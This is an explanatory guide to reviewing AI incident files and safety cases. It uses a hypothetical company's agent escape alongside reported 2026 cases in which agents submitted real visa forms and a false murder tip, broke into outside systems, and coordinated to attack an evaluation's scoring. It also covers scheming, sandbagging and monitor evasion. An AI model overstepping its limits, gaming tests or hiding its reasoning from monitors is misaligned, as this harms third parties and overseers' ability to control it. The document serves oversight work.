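Once the sample is drawn, the reviewer must judge whether Larkfield's staff handled each incident properly. The best available criteria are the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The table turns them into seven questions to ask of any incident file.

| Question | Relevant practices | Records to ask for | Signs of failure |
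|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff classify the event correctly? | 2: organisational and staff readiness | The agent's instructions, the triage note, the severity criteria in force that day | A label or score without reasons |
| Did they detect it in reasonable time? | 3 and 4: monitoring, and testing and securing the monitors | First log entry, alert, acknowledgement, earlier tests of the monitor | An outsider noticed first; gaps in the log |
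| Did they contain it? | 1 and 6: technical controls, and shutdown | Shutdown log, later network traffic, list of revoked credentials | Activity after the recorded stop |
| Did they find the cause? | 5: evidence | Preserved logs and reasoning traces, the investigators' analysis | An explanation that stops at the first fault |
| Did they look for similar cases? | 5: evidence | What they searched, how, and what they found | No search, or a search of one run only |
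| Did they tell the right people? | 8, 9 and 10: affected parties, government, the public | Each notice, with its date and recipient | The affected party learned from the news |
| Did they test the correction? | 7: checking containment before restarting | Test results, the restart decision | Work resumed before the test |

The practices are voluntary. According to National Law Review, they are expressly not legal or compliance guidance, but will probably become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. They are also new, and the real cases below and Larkfield's March incident all happened before October 2026. A reviewer can therefore use the practices to describe what went wrong, but cannot blame anyone for not following them at the time.

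The reviewer should build a timeline from the raw logs before opening Larkfield's after-action report. Someone who reads the company's account first will tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly, as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates the law or a security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem. The AI system need not attack anything. For example, an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident even if every computer involved is secure.

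An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. In the Medicare case, an agent that OpenAI had set to collect public health data accessed three Australian government websites. According to Head Topics, it also got into private files of general Medicare data, though not personal information. Assuming nobody had directed the agent to go beyond public data, this was a control incident for OpenAI. It was also a cybersecurity incident for the Australian government. If a criminal stole Larkfield's model weights, that would be only a cybersecurity incident.

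An Anthropic test model sent visa applications to the State Department, which seems to have been a control incident rather than a security breach. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it there. Nobody had hacked the model, and it did not break into the department's systems. Hoefer considers this very close to the agencies' description of a control incident. A developer that checked only for security breaches would have left it off the list.

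The Philadelphia case is harder to classify. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything with destructive consequences. They did not expressly prohibit submitting forms, as the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports.

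A developer could therefore argue that the model stayed within its instructions. This argument is hard to make under the agencies' definition, which covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, because any sensible operator would have objected to false evidence in a murder case. But the definition also requires the uninstructed action to be "significant", and this one may not have been, since the website's spam filter caught the tip. A reviewer could accept either label if the developer gave its reasons, but should record a failure if the file said only "no policy violated".

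The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so reviewers have to use the developer's own criteria, in the version in force at the time. Official categories are also changing. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 NIST presentation by Raunak and Cihon, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm that AI systems cause. An agent that escaped its sandbox without harming anyone would fit neither. NIST now plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

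### When it happened, when the company knew, when it told anyone

The reviewer should record separately when an event occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer notified those affected. News reports often give a single delay, which leaves unclear whether the developer's monitors were poor or the developer knew and kept quiet.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
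|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Detection | August | 28 September |
| Notification | Mid-September | 7 October |
| From occurrence to detection | About 6 to 10 weeks | 72 days |
| From detection to notification | About 2 to 6 weeks | 9 days |
| Total | 84 days | 81 days |

The ranges for the Medicare case are wide because the public accounts give only the month OpenAI detected the access. The 84-day total comes from TechRadar, and the Philadelphia dates come from the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

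The total delays were almost the same, but the companies' conduct differed. Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reviewer would look mainly at its monitoring. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for at least two weeks before it told the government, so a reviewer would want to know who took part in the decision during that time and what they were waiting for. This difference also matters for legal deadlines, since some run from discovery and others from when the company decides that an event qualifies.

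The date of detection can be disputed. In the Hugging Face case it could be late May, when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board; early July, when the board's host service failed; or 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. A company could choose whichever date made it look quickest. The reviewer should write down both the first record from which a competent person could have recognised the problem and the date somebody did recognise it. A long gap between the two suggests that staff had the information but did not pass it on or understand it.

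Recipients also take time to act on a notification. Head Topics reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government through a low-level public email inbox, and that the agency responsible for Medicare then took four days to investigate and alert the country's cyber defence agency. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the notice arrived. A reviewer would ask whether the chief executive already knew about the incident and, if so, why he did not mention it.

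Evidence can be lost during long delays. Organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. On that schedule, Australian officials would have had six days to save their records of the intrusion, and Philadelphia's police would have had nine. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been gone by then.

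These delays are not unusual among incidents that become public. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, counted 59 such incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. That median excludes undisclosed incidents and doesn't establish how long a developer should take.

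### Judging detection and containment

How quickly a developer should detect an event depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react. An hour's delay might be acceptable for an agent that can only read public pages but not for one that can run code on other companies' servers.

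The reviewer should therefore ask what limits Larkfield had set for this agent and whether its monitors could have detected a breach. The agencies recommend monitoring the model itself, the software that connects it to its tools, the host computer and the network. They also recommend "canaries", decoys placed where no agent should go that set off an alert on any contact. Developers should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses and make sure that agents cannot alter the logs. If Larkfield had never tested the monitor before March, it may have worked that night only by luck.

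The reviewer can check containment by comparing the shutdown log with later computing use and network traffic. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures and tampering as well as agent misbehaviour. If Larkfield's monitor goes offline for an hour while agents keep working, the file should include the reason nobody paused them.

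Stopping the process may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an agent can act through several tools and online services, so it may still be able to act after one computer is isolated. The agencies advise developers to revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the affected environments and remove anything that would let the activity resume, such as a hidden communication channel.

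Developers cannot always contain an incident alone. TechRadar points out that Larkfield can revoke only the credentials it controls. If the agent had obtained a password to the other company's server, that company would have to change it, and could not know to do so until Larkfield told it. Late notice can therefore leave an incident only partly contained, even if Larkfield shut down its own agent within minutes.

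### Finding the cause, and other cases like it

Investigators have to explain how the agent was able to act, why it did so and why nobody stopped it sooner. Company reports often cover only the first of these. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why no one checked it before the tests, or whether the models saw signs that their targets were real and carried on.

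Anthropic's October report covers the models' behaviour in more detail. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company attributes most of the cases in it to "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The visa applications fit that description well, but the Philadelphia tip fits it less clearly because nothing seems to have blocked the model's task. A reviewer should be wary of a cause broad enough to cover nearly any incident.

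Rerunning the agent is a weak test of an explanation. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, 50 reruns have about a 36% chance of showing nothing wrong, so Larkfield could not conclude from 50 clean reruns that the March event was a fluke. The original logs and reasoning traces are better evidence, though the company may withhold parts of its investigation as legally privileged.

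The search for similar cases deserves as much attention as the incident's cause. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found the three intrusions, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The review covered no other kind of test. Before Anthropic announced the results at the end of July, one model had sent the first of the 20 visa applications, in May, and another had sent the false tip, both during ordinary web tasks. A search that included such tasks might have found the tip two months earlier and prevented the other 19 applications, which the model sent in August.

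This is easier to see in hindsight, and a company cannot search everything at once. But the file should state which runs the investigators searched, which they left out and why. The reviewer can then test the search by mixing a few known examples in with ordinary runs and seeing how many Larkfield's staff find.

### Checking who was told, and what

The agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through to reach another. Larkfield would need to notify both the operator of the software mirror and the company whose server the agent reached. The developer should also share timelines and transcripts with the incident responders at those organisations.

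When developers report an incident to government, the agencies want legally required reports to come first. Developers can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which system it compromised. The agencies also want developers to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

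A notice should give the recipient enough detail to act on. If Larkfield writes only that "an automated system may have interacted with your services", the other company cannot find the agent's requests among millions of others. The company needs the times, the network addresses and any account names. Public disclosures often lack detail too. IT Brew reports that fewer than a quarter of the 59 incidents in Manifold's count had a full account of the root cause, and only 12% had the exact model and version.

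The reviewer should compare each notice with what Larkfield knew on the day it sent the notice. An early notice may be incomplete for good reason, and punishing every omission would encourage companies to wait. It is more serious if Larkfield left out something already in the file, or later found an error and never corrected it. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved in its October cases and briefed the White House. In a full review, a reviewer would still ask the agencies what they received and when.

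### Testing the correction

OpenAI's repairs after the July outage show why corrections need to be tested. The repairs may have been sound, but they did not address what the agents had been doing, and the Hugging Face breach happened within a week of the restart.

The agencies advise that before restarting, a developer should rebuild from versions it has verified, check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident. Replaying the agent's recorded actions is a good start, but it proves only that the old route is closed, and the agencies expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. The reviewer should look for a second test in which people or other agents try to find a new route.

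Some corrections change the model instead of its surroundings. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and it has also built tools that detect and block such actions. An obvious test for the visa case would be to give the retrained model many forms that fail to load and count how often it stops. The test should include kinds of tasks absent from the new training, because the model might have learned to behave only in familiar ones.

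Retraining can also make matters worse. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that repairs should not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose Larkfield penalised its model whenever a reasoning trace mentioned getting around a restriction. The model might learn to keep getting around restrictions without mentioning it in its reasoning, in which case the alerts would stop and the correction would seem to have worked.

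If a correction relies on people to act, a reviewer could test it by arranging a harmless false alarm at night and timing the response. This test would suit the monitoring that OpenAI's chief strategy officer described to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had added it so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

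### The outside investigations of the Hugging Face breach

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the developers. The Hugging Face breach is an exception, because on 26 August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published reports on it alongside OpenAI's own.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. A fix that only secured the answers better would therefore not remove the main reason for the attack.

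Most of the evidence about the agents' messages and reasoning had to come from records that OpenAI held. How reliable the findings are therefore depends on whether the investigators chose the logs or received a selection, whether they could read complete reasoning traces and question staff, and whether OpenAI could change the text before publication. If all three organisations worked from the same logs, their agreement on the number of agents confirms that they counted in the same way, but it does not confirm that the logs were complete.

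The conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts. A model's written reasoning may omit what caused an action, and outside investigators can't check it against events that nobody logged. Hugging Face's server records would help because neither the agents nor OpenAI wrote them.

METR set out to examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not whether OpenAI's managers responded properly to the warnings in May and early July. The public account of the managers' response comes mostly from OpenAI and from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. To judge that response, a reviewer would need the internal messages about the board, the file on the July outage and interviews with the people who approved the restart.

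### Scoring Larkfield's March file

Suppose Larkfield's duty engineer escalated the March event and the reviewer's sample now includes the file. The reviewer gives each step two points if the records show competent handling, one if they show part of it, and none if staff failed at the step or left no record of it.

| Step | What the file shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The engineer called it a control incident, gave it a severity of 3 out of 5 and cited the agent's instructions | 2 |
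| Detection | The alert came 21 minutes after the first outside request, and the engineer acknowledged it eight minutes later | 2 |
| Containment | The agent and others like it stopped within five minutes, but nobody recorded revoking the access token it had used | 1 |
| Cause | The investigators blamed the misconfigured mirror and did not ask why the agent had used it | 1 |
| Similar cases | No record of a search | 0 |
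| Reporting | The other company's security team received a full notice, but only after 11 days, and the file does not explain the wait | 1 |
| Correction | The repaired sandbox blocked a replay of the agent's actions, but nobody looked for new routes | 1 |

The total of 8 out of 14 is not very informative, because another file could get the same total with a perfect investigation and no containment. The reviewer therefore needs a rule, fixed before opening any files, for when a file counts as bad in the estimates for the whole list. A reasonable rule is that a file is bad if any step scores zero and the failure could have let harm continue or happen again.

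The missing search meets that test. At the reviewer's request, Larkfield checks every training run that used the same mirror and finds that an agent in a second run had reached an outside server in February. No monitor had flagged it. The reviewer counts the March file as bad, adds the February event to the population and asks Larkfield to notify the server's owner, whose logs have probably expired.

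The reviewer faults the investigation, not the duty engineer, who did well with the information available that night. A second reviewer, scoring the file independently, might give the investigators two points for the cause, reasoning that the mirror was the fault Larkfield could fix. The reviewers could reasonably disagree about that score, but neither could give points for a search that left no record.

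## Testing the argument and evidence of a safety case

A reviewer can compare an incident file with the logs because the incident has already happened. A safety case predicts what will happen. When Larkfield released its coding model in July, nobody could know what customers would do with it, so the reviewer has to judge whether the company's tests and reasoning justified its prediction that the model would cause no serious harm.

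### The parts of a safety case

AI developers usually build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Suppose Larkfield's model refused 990 of 1,000 test requests to write malicious software. To show from this that customers can't get such software from the model, Larkfield would also have to argue that its test requests resemble a determined attacker's, and explain what happens when the attacker tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding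 at least once.

A safety case also has assumptions, a scope and a period of validity. Anthropic uses a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, under which a system is safe only for a given application in a given environment. Larkfield's case for a coding assistant therefore does not cover the same model running a customer's payroll. The top-level claim also needs a threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk would be unacceptable.

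The table shows a shortened version of Larkfield's case, with one defeater (a specific reason for doubt) for each part.

| Part | Larkfield's case | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The model will not cause serious harm when business customers use it as a coding assistant | "Serious harm" has no threshold |
| Scope | Agents work on copies of customers' code and cannot touch live systems | Sales staff have promised one customer an agent that can update its live website |
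| Argument | An agent could do serious harm only if it got past both the sandbox and the monitor | A user could ask for malicious software, which does harm without any escape |
| Evidence | No agent escaped in 5,000 test tasks | The test machines had no internet connection, so agents had little reason to try |
| Assumption | The monitor checks every action before it takes effect | At busy times the monitor checks actions afterwards |
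| Period of validity | Six months, or until the next model version | Larkfield adds new tools every month without changing the version number |

### Looking for defeaters

For each part of the case, the reviewer writes down how it could fail and looks for records that would show whether it has. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false. For example, Larkfield now knows that in February an agent in training reached an outside server and no monitor flagged it. If customers' agents run in the same kind of sandbox, the sandbox and the monitoring can both fail at once.

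Other defeaters, such as the offline test machines, weaken the evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false. The evidence itself may also be wrong, as it would be if Larkfield's scoring script had counted crashed tests as successes.

Even good evidence may support much less than a safety case claims. By the same arithmetic as for incident files, 5,000 tests without an escape show with 95% confidence only that agents escape in fewer than about 0.06% of tasks. If customers run ten million tasks in six months, there could still be about 6,000 escapes. A monitor that stopped 95% of them would miss 300, and it might stop a smaller share when the agents were clever enough to beat the sandbox.

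Larkfield can answer a defeater by producing better evidence, narrowing the claim, or explaining why it accepts the remaining risk. Listing the defeater in the safety case is not enough.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. It did not try to prove that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had no such goals. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm even if it had them. The argument depends on two abilities: stealth, or acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, or knowing about one's own circumstances and using that knowledge. In outline, it runs:

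1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reviewer has to examine the premises and the meaning of the terms. Six people did this for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

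The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It aims for a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. After some background reading, the team worked as follows:

- Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody simply adopted a colleague's view.
- The team checked the case's purpose, scope and logic. Two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.
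- The team drew a model of the whole system with 11 components, including the people who set tasks, the model's memory and tools, and the monitors. DeepMind's tests covered one component, the language model itself.
- Members worked out their own routes to severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
- They weighed the test results and looked for counter-examples to the main premise.
- They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

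### What the reviewers found

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe, but the reviewers thought a developer must still specify what its own claim covers. They adopted a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.

The scope was also unclear. DeepMind described its case as applying to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, the model might help maintain Android, Search or Google Cloud, where one bad change could affect billions of people. The evidence might therefore be adequate for use by a small research group but quite inadequate for use across the company.

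The most important finding is that the first premise lacks the support DeepMind cites for it. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do the same. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing the model to human employees.

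They offered two counter-examples in which large losses occurred without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

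These examples show that one change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show that a misaligned model could deliberately bring about such a change. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' own threshold. An appendix mentions a better example, in which the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on unauthorised positions that a trader had deliberately hidden while under normal supervision. DeepMind's claim was that severe harm could not happen, so it would not be enough to reply that one such case in a large industry shows how well oversight usually works.

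The second premise also had a weakness. DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked one of two abilities, situational awareness or stealth, but the reviewers argued that DeepMind should show the model lacked both. A model with little situational awareness might still do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed, and one with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their controls.

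### Weighing DeepMind's tests

DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, and Gemini did poorly. But nine of the tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools, even if it understood its situation well.

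The five stealth tests were similarly mixed. Two of them, in which the model was asked either to cover its tracks or to get prohibited content past a monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those, models tried to influence people's decisions without being detected and succeeded 35% to 56% of the time.

DeepMind also acknowledged, but did not rule out, the possibility that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging is a particular problem for a safety case about scheming, because a model that could scheme would have a reason to hide the ability.

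Confirmation theory was the technique that proved of little direct use. It measures how much more likely a test result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that a model lacks situational awareness, and the model fails a test for it. Nobody knows how often a model with situational awareness would fail the same test through clumsiness, and the results depend on that rate. To use invented figures, if a model without situational awareness would fail 95% of the time and a model with it 60% of the time, a failure favours the claim by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. A reviewer who began at 50% confidence in the claim would end at 61%. If the model with situational awareness would fail only 30% of the time, the reviewer would end at 76%.

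The problem grows when the reviewer combines tests, because the result depends mainly on how many tests the reviewer counts as independent. At a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 1 each, 11 independent failures would raise the reviewer's estimate from 50% to over 99%, but three would raise it to only 80%.

The reviewers therefore reported no numbers. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the abilities DeepMind measured, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The two members who tried the technique found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, and the paper still suggests trying it if time permits.

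### What the reviewers recommended

Many of the recommendations are about what a developer should hand over at the start: the decision the case supports, a description of the whole system and where it will run, the logs and designs of the tests, and an honest account of the argument's weakest parts. The developer should also set measurable conditions under which the case expires. DeepMind had extended its case to immediate successors of its models within four months, while working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine it.

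The most useful advice for reviewers is to list possible routes to harm and weak points themselves before reading the developer's list, because people find it hard to think of a danger that a confidently written document has left out. Reviewers who have close contact with the developer can send an incomplete case back early instead of spending months reconstructing what is missing. The paper also recommends naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, so that criticism is less personal.

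The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, but DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters the review lists, including that models may act faster than people can supervise them. It still expected its case to hold in the near future, without estimating the risk from these defeaters or explaining why that risk was acceptable. A reviewer of any safety case can easily collect the doubts the developer has already admitted and ask what it did about each one.

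Some of the criticism may be too demanding. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant the paper as research. They also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish because it would take some three billion tests without a failure. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it applies to every frontier model, so it does not help distinguish a good AI safety case from a bad one. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

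The exercise also does not establish that Assurance 2.0 works better than another method. Bloomfield, who helped create it, co-wrote the paper, and the team had no comparison group. Members could already see many of the problems after first reading the case alone and pooling their notes. The structured work that followed made their doubts more precise and better supported, but it left some good early points undeveloped, such as one about the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between.

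### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The DeepMind reviewers often had to note that something was missing from the published paper without knowing whether it existed inside the company. METR has had more access at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the assessment.

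Its review in spring 2026 shows more clearly what access can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that progress in automating AI research would give early warning of the same danger in other fields. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

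For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. They also talked in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements within three weeks and finished the review in just over seven. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

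METR judged the strength of the reasoning separately from whether it agreed with each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | The reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

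METR disputed the survey in particular. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, they would all have ticked that box, and the survey would have looked unanimous. The survey's title and wording also made its purpose clear, which might have nudged people towards the lower answer.

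Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review. Readers of the public report could not have found the error. METR dropped the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

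METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic had assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology was. It had also considered only full automation, but AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Reviewers should follow METR in judging both the conclusion and the case for it, because a conclusion can be right even when the case for it is poor. Some of METR's evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement in April does not show that Anthropic had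 enough evidence to release it.

Even a reviewer with good access has to know which version of a report is under review. Anthropic revised its separate report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 while METR was examining it, and METR published reviews of both versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

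Outside review of these reports isn't automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, may request it. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

### Safety cases for training runs

Most safety cases concern a model that already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for training runs, during which the model is still changing. It grouped its initial guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Under the last of these, a reviewer could check whether the safety case for a new run addresses incidents from earlier runs. In November, OpenAI announced that it had added safety cases to its process.

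A safety case for training has to rely less on the model's good behaviour, because nobody yet knows how the model will behave. At this stage OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

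A reviewer would look for an obvious defeater, which is that the model in training may become better at escaping the sandbox than the models used to test it. OpenAI could respond by repeating the test at set points during training with the latest version of the model. The safety case should then state how far training may go before the next test and what result would stop the run.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a more general trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the leaders want companies to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist also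 accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the threshold. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. They look for evidence that supports this, interpret doubtful evidence favorably, and produce a document so long that few people read it critically. Anthropic estimates that a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages.

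The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In the preceding years, BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

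Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, including design flaws that could bring leaking fuel into contact with very hot pipes. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the accident. But the people involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it had not made the extent of this clear to its customer.

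This is strong evidence that a safety case can do harm by reassuring people, but it does not show that safety cases usually fail. Haddon-Cave wanted to improve them, not abolish them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, and closely involving the people who operate the system in writing them.

Counter-cases address confirmation bias most directly. Someone is assigned to argue that the system is not safe enough, and the developer has to answer. The DeepMind reviewers took this approach from Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer. For Larkfield, a counter-case might argue that customers will switch off the confirmation prompts because they slow down work, that agents will then act on live systems, and that the monitor will not keep up. A counter-case only has to show that Larkfield hasn't justified its claim, not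 that harm will occur. It can also become a formality if the same colleague writes one before every release and nothing changes.

Independent challenge can also help test a safety case, but the challenger needs time to read the evidence, the skill to understand it and a real possibility of rejecting the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for approving BAE Systems' work without checking it properly. A reviewer can look in the file for signs of whether these conditions were met. If Larkfield's dissent report raised twelve objections and the final safety case is identical to the draft, either the objections were all poor or nobody took them seriously.

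The developer can also state in advance what would void the case. In November 2004 a hot-air duct failed on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave regarded as a missed warning. A rule that any such failure reopened the safety case would have made the event harder to treat as a routine repair. Larkfield might state that its case lapses if:

- any agent reaches an outside system without the monitor flagging it;
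- the model, sandbox or monitor changes in a way that the tests did not cover;
- customers gain a tool that can change live systems;
- customers run more than ten million tasks before the six months are up.

The reviewer should check these conditions against operating records, because a condition gives no protection if nobody monitors it. If the February event had come to light after release, the first condition would have required Larkfield to reconsider.

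### Choosing which claims to test

Few reviewers will have the four person-months that the DeepMind review took. Suppose two people have two weeks, or about 150 hours in total, to review Larkfield's safety case. They should spend the first day reading it separately and noting their doubts, then decide how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

A claim matters most if the top-level claim fails without it. It matters less if another claim can take its place. Suppose Larkfield's case rests on four claims:

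- A: the sandbox contains the agents;
- B: the monitor stops any agent that gets out;
- C: the model will not write dangerous malicious software for users;
- D: customers received the version that Larkfield tested.

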